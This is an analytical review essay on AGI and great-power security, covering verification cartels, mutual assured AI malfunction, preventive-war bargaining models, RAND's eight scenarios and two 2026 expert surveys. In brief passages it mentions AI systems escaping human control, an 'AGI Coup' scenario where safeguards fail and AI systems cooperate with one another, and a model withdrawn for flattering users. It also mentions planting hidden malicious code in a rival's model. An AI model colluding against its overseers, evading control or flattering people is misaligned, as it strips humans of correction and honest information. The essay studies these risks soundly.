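Brundage is more hopeful, arguing that the most advanced AI depends on huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers, so inspectors could track the chips and check how developers use them. Special hardware might confirm that a developer was following the rules without revealing the model. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI has such convenient points of control, and they cite DeepSeek's success despite American limits on chip exports. The success of such inspections therefore depends largely on whether the best models continue to need so many advanced chips and whether the privacy-preserving hardware works.

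Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit AI itself to fail, so they propose making AI-enabled weapons look different from civilian products. Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground, which made it easier for outsiders to tell them apart.

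A "cartel" of leading states and companies would do this job for AI. Its members might put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on special chips or separate networks, and require it to explain its decisions in ways people can check. They would audit one another's systems. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to get advanced military AI from members. The cartel would be modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict what nuclear technology they export to countries that do not accept safeguards.

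Companies might join for commercial reasons. Some buyers pay more for certified wood, and American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also help with enforcement in ways that companies cannot, as they do in the Kimberley Process for diamonds. An AI company that wanted military contracts would have a similar reason to accept the cartel's standards.

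The watermark can show that a marked system is military, but not that an unmarked one is civilian. A cheating government would leave the mark off, and inspectors would again have to search civilian systems. Vaynman and Volpe answer that early standards would make later cheating more difficult and expensive, as nuclear safeguards did for Iran. That may work for missiles and ships with special hardware, but it is less convincing for planning or intelligence work, where armed forces can use an ordinary commercial model, as US forces have done with Claude.

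Vaynman and Volpe recognise that their proposed cartel depends on several conditions. Being first to AGI must not let a state eliminate its rivals, there must be no large or lasting advantage in blurring the line between civilian and military weapons, and the rules must not expose companies' secrets. The cartel can therefore work only if Fearon is mostly right. If AGI did make a disarming strike possible, no member could safely trust the others to keep the rules.

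### Questions that narrow AI could not have raised

A study of narrow AI could have raised more of these questions than the collection's title suggests. A program that finds submarines is enough to raise doubts about second-strike capability, and image-recognition software is already hard to classify as civilian or military. Video-editing tools can spread distrust, and makers of self-driving cars can cut corners to beat a competitor.

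Other questions arise only when one system can do many kinds of intellectual work. A narrow submarine detector threatens one part of a nuclear force, and the defender can respond with mobile launchers or smuggled bombs. Only a more general system could speed up research on countering all of these at once, so Pimpale's argument would make little sense for a narrow one. A narrow biological tool might help an expert design a disease, but Fearon's amateur terrorist would need help with the whole project. Kreps's long wait also depends on governments expecting a single technology to transform most of their work, which they don't expect of better drone guidance.

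The question furthest from narrow AI is whether people could lose control of a system that plans and acts on its own across many fields. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete". Brundage, who came from outside the discipline, is the only author in the collection to discuss loss of control at any length.

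## Proposals to deter or attack a rival's AI project

In the RAND and Perry World House collection, Brundage listed an attack on a rival's AI among the dangers of a race. Six months earlier, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

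### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The proposal known as mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to build superintelligence alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might fire missiles at a data centre or use a cyberattack to spoil a training run, the long computation that produces a model. If every government expects this, none should think it worthwhile to race for dominance.

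In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes two reasons to expect countries to sabotage a rival's AI project. If only the rival had superintelligence, it might overwhelm other countries as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If it lost control of its AI, those countries would be in danger too. They would therefore have a reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or fail.

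The paper both predicts that great powers will behave this way and recommends it. Delaney separates these claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The recommendation is that the United States and China develop superintelligence slowly and together, with the threat of sabotage preventing either from rushing ahead. A reader could accept the prediction and still think that living this way would be terrible.

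For the threat to keep the peace, all of the following have to be true:

- A state that had superintelligence alone could dominate its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons.
- The rivals would recognise this while they still had time to act.
- They could find the project and do it lasting damage.
- They would rather risk a wider war than fall behind.
- The leading state would give up its attempt instead of retaliating or moving the work underground.
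- Each side could check that the other had really stopped.

If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, the assumption about domination is false, though a frightened government might believe it anyway.

### Why a weakening state might attack now

War is expensive, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational leaders might still fail to reach one.

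One cause is private information. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. The Japanese had better intelligence about both armies, but they could not convince Russia of their strength without revealing how they planned to win. Two governments with secret AI models could have the same difficulty.

The other cause is a commitment problem, which can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its later strength, but as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know that this promise will be worthless once that state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both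 causes to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as more important. If that is right, the openness that Kreps recommends would remove only part of the danger, because a government that could see its rival's progress perfectly would still have no reason to trust the rival's promises.

Some arithmetic shows when an attack pays. Suppose two states dispute something that yields a benefit of 1 every year, such as control of a trade route. The declining state would win a war now with probability q1. From next year its chance would be q2. War settles the dispute for good and costs the declining state c. The weight d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of a benefit of 1 next year. A benefit of 1 every year for ever is then worth 1 + d + d² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − d). For the declining state:

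Value of war now = q1 ÷ (1 − d) − c

To avoid war, the rising state can give up the whole benefit this year, which is worth 1. Next year it will be stronger, and it will offer only enough to stop the other side from fighting, which is whatever war would be worth to the declining state by then. So:

Most that peace can offer = 1 + d × (q2 ÷ (1 − d) − c)

Let d be 0.9, so that a permanent benefit is worth 10, and let c be 1. If the declining state has an even chance of winning now, war is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If its chance falls to 0.45 next year, peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − 1) = 4.15, so the state should accept peace. If its chance falls to 0.3, peace is worth at most 2.8, so it should attack.

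This calculation gives the rising state all the bargaining power once it is stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining state makes the offers, so it also keeps what the rising state saves by not fighting. If war would also reduce the rising state's payoff by 1, the best peace after a fall to 0.3 is worth 4.6 to the declining state, and attacking is no longer better than peace. After a fall to 0.2, the best peace is worth 3.7, and attacking is again better. The size of the fall needed to cause war therefore depends on which state has more bargaining power, but a large enough fall leads to war in both versions.

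### Size, speed and the kind of AI

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. The table again uses the version in which the rising state makes the offers, and compares a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 in one year with the same fall over four years.

| Chance of winning this year and next | War now | Most that peace can offer | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, then 0.45 | 4.0 | 4.15 | No |
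| 0.45, then 0.40 | 3.5 | 3.7 | No |
| 0.40, then 0.35 | 3.0 | 3.25 | No |
| 0.35, then 0.30 | 2.5 | 2.8 | No |
| 0.50, then 0.30 | 4.0 | 2.8 | Yes |

When power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival a little at a time, though in the first year of the slow decline it would have to give up 85% of the disputed benefit to keep the peace. In the fast decline, even 100% is not enough. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting.

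The best theoretical reason to study general AI separately is that it might shift the balance of power further and faster than narrow AI. Better drone guidance might raise a country's chances in one kind of battle by a few percentage points, and its rivals could copy the software before it changed much else. An AI that did most intellectual work could improve weapons, codebreaking, factories and military planning at the same time. If it also sped up AI research, the balance might shift faster than governments could renegotiate.

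The difference is not absolute. A narrow system that suddenly located every enemy submarine could greatly shift power, while general AI that took decades to spread would resemble the upper rows of the table. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar distinction in *The Manhattan Trap*. They think a country might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case other countries could keep up. They argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and could also defeat nuclear deterrents.

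### When war costs too much

The result changes if war is catastrophic, for example if c is 20 instead of 1. War at even odds is then worth 5 − 20 = −15, and even certain victory is worth −10. The declining state can always give in and get nothing, so its position next year cannot be worth less than zero. Peace can therefore be worth at least 1 to it, and attacking is worse than peace however far or fast power shifts.

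Powell reaches a similar result by measuring the damage from war as the share of the prize it destroys. For very patient states, an attack is worthwhile if the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the prize that survives, exceeds the share destroyed. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, no fall is large enough.

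Nuclear weapons should therefore prevent most preventive wars between great powers, including wars over AI. There are two ways to avoid this conclusion, and MAIM depends on at least one of them.

Losing the race might be much worse than getting nothing. If Chinese leaders expected an American superintelligence to destroy their state, they might value losing at −30 rather than zero. Peace would then be worth 1 − 27 = −26, and they would prefer even a war worth −15.

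Sabotage might also have a much lower c than war. An untraceable cyberattack could have a low c even between nuclear powers. But sabotage also achieves less, because engineers may have a damaged data centre running again within months, whereas war in the model settles the dispute for good. Unless the attacker uses the delay to catch up or negotiate, it will soon face the same decision against a more careful opponent.

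### The argument against racing

Katzke and Futerman published their paper three months before *Superintelligence Strategy*. They criticised the view that the United States should race for superintelligence because it would bring decisive military power. If superintelligence would bring such power, and governments put their survival first, China and Russia have a strong reason to attack the American project.

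The United States could escape this danger if its rivals did not understand superintelligence, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the project would probably be too large to hide. If the rivals had a good chance of winning, the United States could not count on coming first. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble on a limited attack with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping to contain the war that followed.

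They agree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about why a rival would attack, but they want a verified agreement instead of a standing threat. In their view the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better by racing whatever the other did. They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their case, because that assumption fits a single government project better than companies that train ever more capable models to sell to the public. Vaynman and Volpe's doubts about inspecting AI also apply here.

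Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumptions about military advantage and rational states without defending them. Their argument should trouble anyone who wants to race on the basis of those assumptions, but it is not evidence that an attack is likely.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) quickly questioned whether MAIM could work. Mazarr's essay summarizes their objections. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to start one. A state that reached superintelligence first could also block the attack, so the threat might fail just when it was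 needed. The analysts feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other's research with near paranoia.

Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of its Cold War model. Nuclear peace depended on neither superpower being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

Delaney collected replies to several of these objections. An attacker may not need to hit every target, because computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places. It could hide malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so, which might stop the armed forces from trusting the model with sensitive work. On the missing threshold, Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the uncertainty still makes Russia more cautious.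 A state could start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter before it considered missiles.

These replies make it more plausible that threats could slow a race, but they do less to show that the result would be stable. States can usually survive a mistake over one drone, but if the theory behind MAIM is correct, a mistake about superintelligence could end one side's independence or start a war between them. The leading state could also add computing power in such small amounts that its rival never had a clear occasion to act, a tactic Delaney calls "salami-slicing".

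Delaney also put numbers on the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might attack:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

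Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as a prediction. Taken literally, they also give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China acts and the United States does not back down, which is a high risk for a policy meant to keep the peace. The numbers are one researcher's judgements, and the actions they cover range from cyberattacks to high-altitude nuclear explosions, so 17% is not an estimate of the chance of war. But anyone who recommends MAIM needs a reason to think this outcome is less likely or less dangerous than it appears.

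### Which state would attack?

The most detailed study of the question is Burdette and Demelash (2025), *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, published by RAND. They define the factors that make a state more likely to launch a preventive attack and apply them to three scenarios. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their list: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether its leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

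Three of these refine the calculation above. The inevitability of conflict is a new factor, because the simple model assumes there is a dispute. A government may see a friendly country grow much stronger and never consider attacking it. It has more reason to worry about a rival it expects to make extreme demands later.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This finding is a problem for MAIM, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader.

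The model suggests that a state that had AGI alone might be tempted to attack if its rival was about to catch up, because it too would be in decline. If its chance of winning a war was going to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, war at a cost of 1 would be worth 8 to it and the best peace only 4.6. It might also expect its AI to reduce the cost of the war. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent.

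China might not want to attack even if it fell behind. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Such a government would want to spy on American laboratories, so destroying them would be counterproductive. According to Mazarr, most reports agree that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

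Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still need to make the products. Such gradual progress would keep the world in the upper rows of the table, where no single year brings a decline large enough to justify war. This is a judgement about the future, and AI that speeds up its own development could prove him wrong.

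Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, avoid falling far behind and protect itself against attacks and accidents. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, so the commitment problem remains.

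### Could the leading state promise restraint?

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote in a reply to critics that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether a leading state could earn that trust, and consider how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival.

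International relations scholars have long studied how governments make promises believable. One method is for a government to tie its own hands, for instance by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Patell and Guest give two reasons why this works badly for very powerful AI.

One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that a penalty that would restrain a government today may seem trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. An aggressive government could behave well until it had overwhelming power and then break its word.

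The type shift problem is that intentions change. Even if China trusted the current American government, it would know that elections bring in new leaders and that having great power can change people. Standard models of credible promises assume a government's character stays fixed, so a signal that works in those models can fail if the government's character changes.

Patell and Guest therefore also look for ways to remove the United States' option of trampling on other countries' sovereignty. The United States could write respect for that sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI models, or use hardware to keep models from gaining certain capabilities. It could also change who in the government is allowed to use the most powerful systems. Some of their other ideas depend on technology that does not exist. Delaney doubts that the United States could bind itself in advance, and thinks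 it might refuse to restrict its models so tightly.

The strongest part of Patell and Guest's argument is that the promise may not have to be very convincing. China might doubt that AI can bring total dominance, that the United States is on course to get it, or that Washington would use it to trample China. If Chinese leaders give each of these an even chance, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. In the model with c at 1, suppose their position next year is worth 4 if nothing changes and zero if the United States tramples them. Peace can then be worth 1 + 0.9 × (7/8 × 4) = 4.15 to them, slightly more than the 4 they would get from war. If they put each chance at 60%, the value of peace falls to about 3.8 and attacking becomes the better choice. A modest change in their beliefs about American intentions could therefore determine whether they attack. They might also expect to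 catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to hold until then.

### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

Mueller notes that a motive for war is not enough to cause one. Leaders also have to decide that attacking is a good idea, and many things could dissuade them. He sorts these into three approaches.

Protect and preempt means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can hide its data centres, strengthen them, defend them or build spares. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and doing it may slow its research. The attacker can also target whatever remains exposed, including power lines, chip factories and the researchers themselves. Mueller adds that good defences do little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing to try, as some cyberattacks might. This approach can also include striking the attacker's weapons first. Between the United States and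 China, such a strike could start the war it was meant to prevent.

"Threaten and respond" means deterring an attack by threatening retaliation that would hurt the attacker more than the attack would help it. The United States already has large armed forces, so this might be cheaper than protecting everything. Nuclear weapons probably discourage a massive missile attack, but nobody would believe a threat to use them over a damaged cable. Threatening to do the same damage in return may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might willingly lose its own AI project to destroy a better one. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish, and the United States might never find out who had corrupted a training run, though it would know who had bombed its data centres.

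Reassurance and rewards aim to make peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, as an example of what can happen without them. Joint research or shared technology might make an American lead easier for China to accept. He argues that rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. But reputations change slowly, and a suspicious government will notice whatever fits its suspicions.

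Governments will probably combine these approaches, but some of them undermine each other. The clearest conflict is over whether data centres should be easy to attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading them out and strengthening them, so that an attack would achieve less. MAIM works only if they stay vulnerable, because otherwise the threat of sabotage isn't credible. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. Governments would find this advice hard to follow, because weak security would also help thieves and terrorists.

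Mueller favours measures that help one approach without harming the others. Spare capacity protects a country without threatening anyone, although it costs money. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks seem useful in every case. Frelinger and Mueller say that resilience also keeps leaders' long-term options open.

### What leaders believe

In the bargaining model, a government decides whether to go to war based on its beliefs about its current chances of winning, how far those chances will fall, and what it would lose by attacking. Mueller argues that these beliefs matter more for deterrence than the actual speed of progress or effects of AGI. A government could attack over a danger that did not exist, or do nothing about a real one.

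Mueller finds some reassurance in history, because wars between states are rare and leaders tend to avoid risks they can see. He also observes that major wars usually involve clever leaders who decide badly despite having fairly good information, and he doesn't expect AI to prevent such mistakes.

Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since telling leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack. But MAIM cannot work unless leaders believe AI could become that powerful, and Delaney lists raising China's concern about a race to superintelligence among the policies that MAIM's supporters might adopt. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, raising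 that concern could create a danger of war that did not exist before.

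## Which states would gain power from AGI: a 2026 framework and two expert surveys

Governments might fight over AGI because of what they expect it to do for them, and those expectations could be wrong. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026), Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, sets out mechanisms by which the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI approaches. A country could win the race to build AGI and still end up weaker, for example if it automated jobs faster than its politics could cope with.

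Stokes's most contested advice is about what the United States should do if China reaches AGI first. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best American models are months ahead of China's. Stokes thinks a surprise Chinese breakthrough could erase that lead, and he points to China's progress in robotics. He wants Washington to study in advance whether diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks or missile strikes on data centres could stop China, possibly before it has built AGI. He calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, as the French technology site Developpez.com reported. He also considers stealing the technology, though he notes that American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves for that kind of spying for decades.

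A short Chinese lead would not justify a war with a nuclear power. Stokes's extreme options therefore make sense only if AGI would bring a great deal of power and the first country to get it would keep that power for a long time. Other researchers disagree about both assumptions.

### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight scenarios. The researchers drafted them from published work, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They chose extreme outcomes over likely ones because even a small chance of disaster can justify planning. In the first four scenarios, several actors are in a close race to build AGI, and in the last four, one actor leads.

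| Scenario | Who gains | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies | The United States and its allies | Allies help keep chips from rivals, and defence keeps pace with attack |
| Cold War 2 | China, which reaches parity | AGI stays expensive, and neither side can deny it to the other |
| The Wild Frontier | Neither superpower | AGI becomes cheap, and armed groups and companies get it too |
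| The Corked Bottle | Nobody yet | An accident leads to a treaty, which both superpowers quietly evade |
| The New '90s | The United States | Washington takes control of AGI and keeps rivals over a year behind |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China | AGI suits central control, and democracies suffer unemployment and unrest |
| The AGI Coup | The AI systems | Safeguards fail, and the systems cooperate with one another |
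| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Nobody | China fears permanent decline and risks a war |

Pavel and colleagues describe the degree of centralisation as perhaps the most crucial factor. The interviewees thought it was important, and the researchers arranged the scenarios around it, but the scenarios can't show that it matters most. An American gain, a gain for America's rivals, a loss for both and a halt to AGI each appear once among the first four scenarios and once among the last four, so a reader can't tell who wins from how many actors can build AGI.

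The scenarios' outcomes also depend heavily on other assumptions. In the New '90s, AI is far better at finding software vulnerabilities than at fixing them, so the US government decides it cannot let the technology spread. In the coalition scenario, attack and defence stay roughly even, and wide use makes society more resilient because ordinary organisations can protect themselves cheaply. The balance between attack and defence helps determine how centralised AGI becomes, so it is at least as good a starting point as centralisation.

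Authoritarian Advantage relies on a more doubtful assumption. Dictators often get bad information because their subordinates fear telling them the truth. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could solve this problem by being loyal and truthful. But an adviser can be loyal without being truthful, and the ruler's officials would help train the AGI. OpenAI has already had to withdraw a model that flattered its users, and an AI that flattered a dictator would give no better information than a frightened subordinate.

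The scenarios are most useful as a list of things to watch. For example, the New '90s scenario would become less plausible if China obtained enough advanced chips despite export controls. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed mainly AI experts, who may have paid too much attention to technical causes. They don't estimate how likely each scenario is, so the fact that the United States gains in only two of the eight doesn't mean its odds of gaining are one in four.

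### How much AGI would help an army

Weisiger expects AGI to give its first owner real military advantages, but smaller ones than many people imagine. He separates the benefits of better decisions from those of faster ones.

Better decisions can only help so much, because enemies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has enough reserves for only one of them. An attack succeeds 80% of the time where there are no reserves and 20% of the time where there are some. If the defender decides by tossing a coin, the attacker will succeed half the time, however intelligent it is. Weisiger gives the example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The plan was brilliant, but the German army could have been encircled if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan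 could still have failed.

In the same example, AGI could still help the attacker by improving its technology. If AGI designed weapons that raised the two success rates to 90% and 50%, the attacker would succeed 70% of the time against the same coin. With the old weapons but much better surveillance, it might see where the reserves had gone and succeed 80% of the time. Weisiger is right that superior planning alone would rarely be decisive, but much of the case for AGI's military importance is that it could invent new technology.

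He argues that enemies adapt to new inventions. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that gave one side a large advantage would become the other side's main target, so an army using AGI would need a constant supply of replacements. Cyberattacks would also be limited, since AGI has no reliable way into computers disconnected from outside networks. A new military AGI might also have blind spots that an enemy could exploit.

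Because armies have to replace their losses, AGI's effect on military power depends partly on its effect on the economy. If AGI also made a country's factories much more productive, the country could replace its losses faster than its enemy. Weisiger's argument is therefore strongest for a state that uses AGI in its military headquarters but still has an ordinary economy.

Even a decisive victory might not bring political control. The United States could not impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq, despite its ample military strength. Weisiger expects AGI propaganda to make occupation harder in one respect, because people who suspect a message comes from a foreign machine may become more nationalist. He concludes that pursuing military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about it. If he is right, a plan to bomb Chinese data centres would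 be a response to a mostly imaginary danger.

### Inventing AGI or putting it to use

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a general-purpose technology takes decades to raise productivity, and that most of the gain comes from using it in many ordinary industries. The country that spreads it best can therefore economically overtake the country that invented it. Ding criticises the common view that a country rises by dominating a new industry and collecting the profits.

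Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century and had outstanding scientists. But the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools through American manufacturing. Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which was better at spreading computers through its economy. In both cases Ding emphasises a wide supply of competent engineers over a small number of brilliant ones. Horowitz's adoption capacity theory also distinguishes inventing a technology from using it, but it is about armed forces, while Ding writes about whole economies.

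RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario fits Ding's theory well. In it, China gains by using AGI throughout its society and selling related technology abroad, without needing the best model. Whether China would have this advantage is uncertain. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* questions it, despite Beijing's emphasis on spreading AI. Observers also disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes a strategy that combines AGI with wide use.

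Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to learn to use. If AI agents can do part of the work of adoption, a country with few engineers could rent some of the skills it lacks according to Ding's theory.

That would speed up adoption, though perhaps less than it seems. A factory might need two years to replace its software, then three to retrain its staff, then five to install new machines. If AI agents cut the time for software and training by 90%, the whole job would take five and a half years instead of ten, with almost all of that time spent installing machines. Countries would compete less on engineers and more on electricity, chips, construction and regulators' willingness to let AI make decisions.

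Ding's broad claim that use matters more than invention could still hold after this change, even if his explanation did not, because a supply of engineers would no longer be the main reason some countries used the technology better. An important exception is if the best agents came only from American companies and Washington decided who could rent them. The United States would then also control other countries' adoption, and invention and use would be much harder to separate than they were with machine tools.

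Faster adoption could also make a short lead more valuable. Using a stylised growth model covering 2025 to 2045, RAND compared a world of narrow tools with one of autonomous agents and estimated that adopting agents could add 3.8 percentage points to economic growth. If a country grew that much faster than its rival for ten years, the ratio of its economy to the rival's would rise by about 40%.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models when such a lead would last. It tracks the gaps between two competing economies in AI quality, adoption, and hardware. Better AI encourages wider adoption, which produces lessons that improve the AI and profits that pay for more hardware. The follower can narrow the gaps by copying the leader.

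A much simpler sum shows how the contest between these forces works. Let g be the size of the lead, a the share by which use and reinvestment increase it each year, and b the share that the follower removes by copying. Then:

Next year's lead = g × (1 + a − b)

If b is 0.3, a 10% lead shrinks to about 3.5% in ten years when a is 0.2, and grows to about 26% when a is 0.4. Whether the lead shrinks or grows depends on which of a and b is larger, not on the lead's original size.

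Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found both results. Wide use and reinvestment could make a lead permanent, even without AI that improves itself. This supports Ding's emphasis on use but undermines the idea that technology always spreads and narrows the gaps between countries. Spreading AI through the leader's own economy can enlarge its lead, while the spread of AI from one country to another reduces it. People call both "diffusion" and often switch between the two meanings when arguing about AGI.

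The follower's chances are best while the gap is small. Sytsma found that early action could delay or prevent dominance from use and investment, but little worked once AI was rapidly improving itself. The model assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably and keep control of it. Each assumption probably makes a runaway lead look easier to achieve than it would be.

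### What two surveys asked

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in July 2026, reports a survey of more than 350 foreign policy experts from around the world. They used sliders from 0 to 100 to predict how many actors would be able to build frontier AI (the most advanced AI) in 2035 and how coherent the rules governing AI would be by then.

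The answers to these two questions define four possible worlds. Either a few actors or dozens of states and other groups could build frontier AI, and the rules could be coherent or fragmented in each case. The experts mostly agreed that the rules would be fragmented. More than 80% gave coherence a score below 50, and the median was 29. They split over who could build frontier AI, with 46% expecting two or three actors and 54% expecting dozens.

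If everyone answered both questions, these totals imply that between 26% and 46% of experts expected a few builders and fragmented rules, while between 34% and 54% expected many builders and fragmented rules. Fewer than 20% expected either of the worlds with coherent rules.

CFR also asked what might change these predictions. More than 60% of respondents thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the technology, and 53% thought a US–China conflict would. More surprisingly, 43% thought a binding international treaty would too, perhaps because they were thinking of the agreements that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 70% thought a treaty or a serious accident would make the rules more coherent.

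The 46–54 split is easy to misread. Most respondents had a definite view on who could build frontier AI, and only 10% scored between 40 and 60, so an average would describe few of them. Some may also have understood the question differently. If dozens of countries could build models as good as the best of 2026 by 2035, but only two could build the best of 2035, one expert could call that diffusion and another concentration. The researchers' categories also conflict, since a world in which only the United States and China can build AGI counts as concentrated in CFR's survey but as decentralised in RAND's Cold War 2.

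The second survey drew on people closer to American decision-making. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports how 111 national security practitioners and experts answered 70 questions between April 30 and July 15, 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. Among the respondents, 47% had worked in the US defence department and 36% in the State Department, and nearly a quarter had served in government for at least 20 years.

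| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| When AGI will arrive | Median best guess 2032; median date for 90% confidence 2040 |
| AI and the risk of US–China escalation | 54% expect a higher risk |
| AI and nuclear deterrence or strategic stability | 76% expect an effect |
| Cyberattack and defence in the near term | 57% expect attackers to benefit more |
| AI beyond human control, with no way to regain it | 33% expect this within 10 years |
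| AI causing at least 10 million deaths by 2050 | 40% put the chance at 5% or more |

These practitioners expect AGI much sooner than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, whose pooled forecast was 2047. The dates are not directly comparable because the surveys used different questions and models improved a great deal between the two surveys. The practitioners also expect AI to benefit attackers more than defenders, which resembles the condition that leads Washington to take control in RAND's New '90s scenario.

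### What the experts' answers are worth

Neither survey establishes which state would gain power from AGI. CFR asked who could build frontier AI, which is one part of power. The Institute for Security and Technology's 54% figure is about the danger of escalation, and the two countries could become more likely to fight without either becoming stronger. The figure also concerns AI in general, so it provides little evidence about what AGI would add.

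Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which would put the 54% between 45% and 63%. The institute chose people for their experience, so we cannot infer what American officials as a whole believe, even within that margin. The respondents' expertise is also limited, since a retired general, for example, may know how armies adopt weapons but have no special knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

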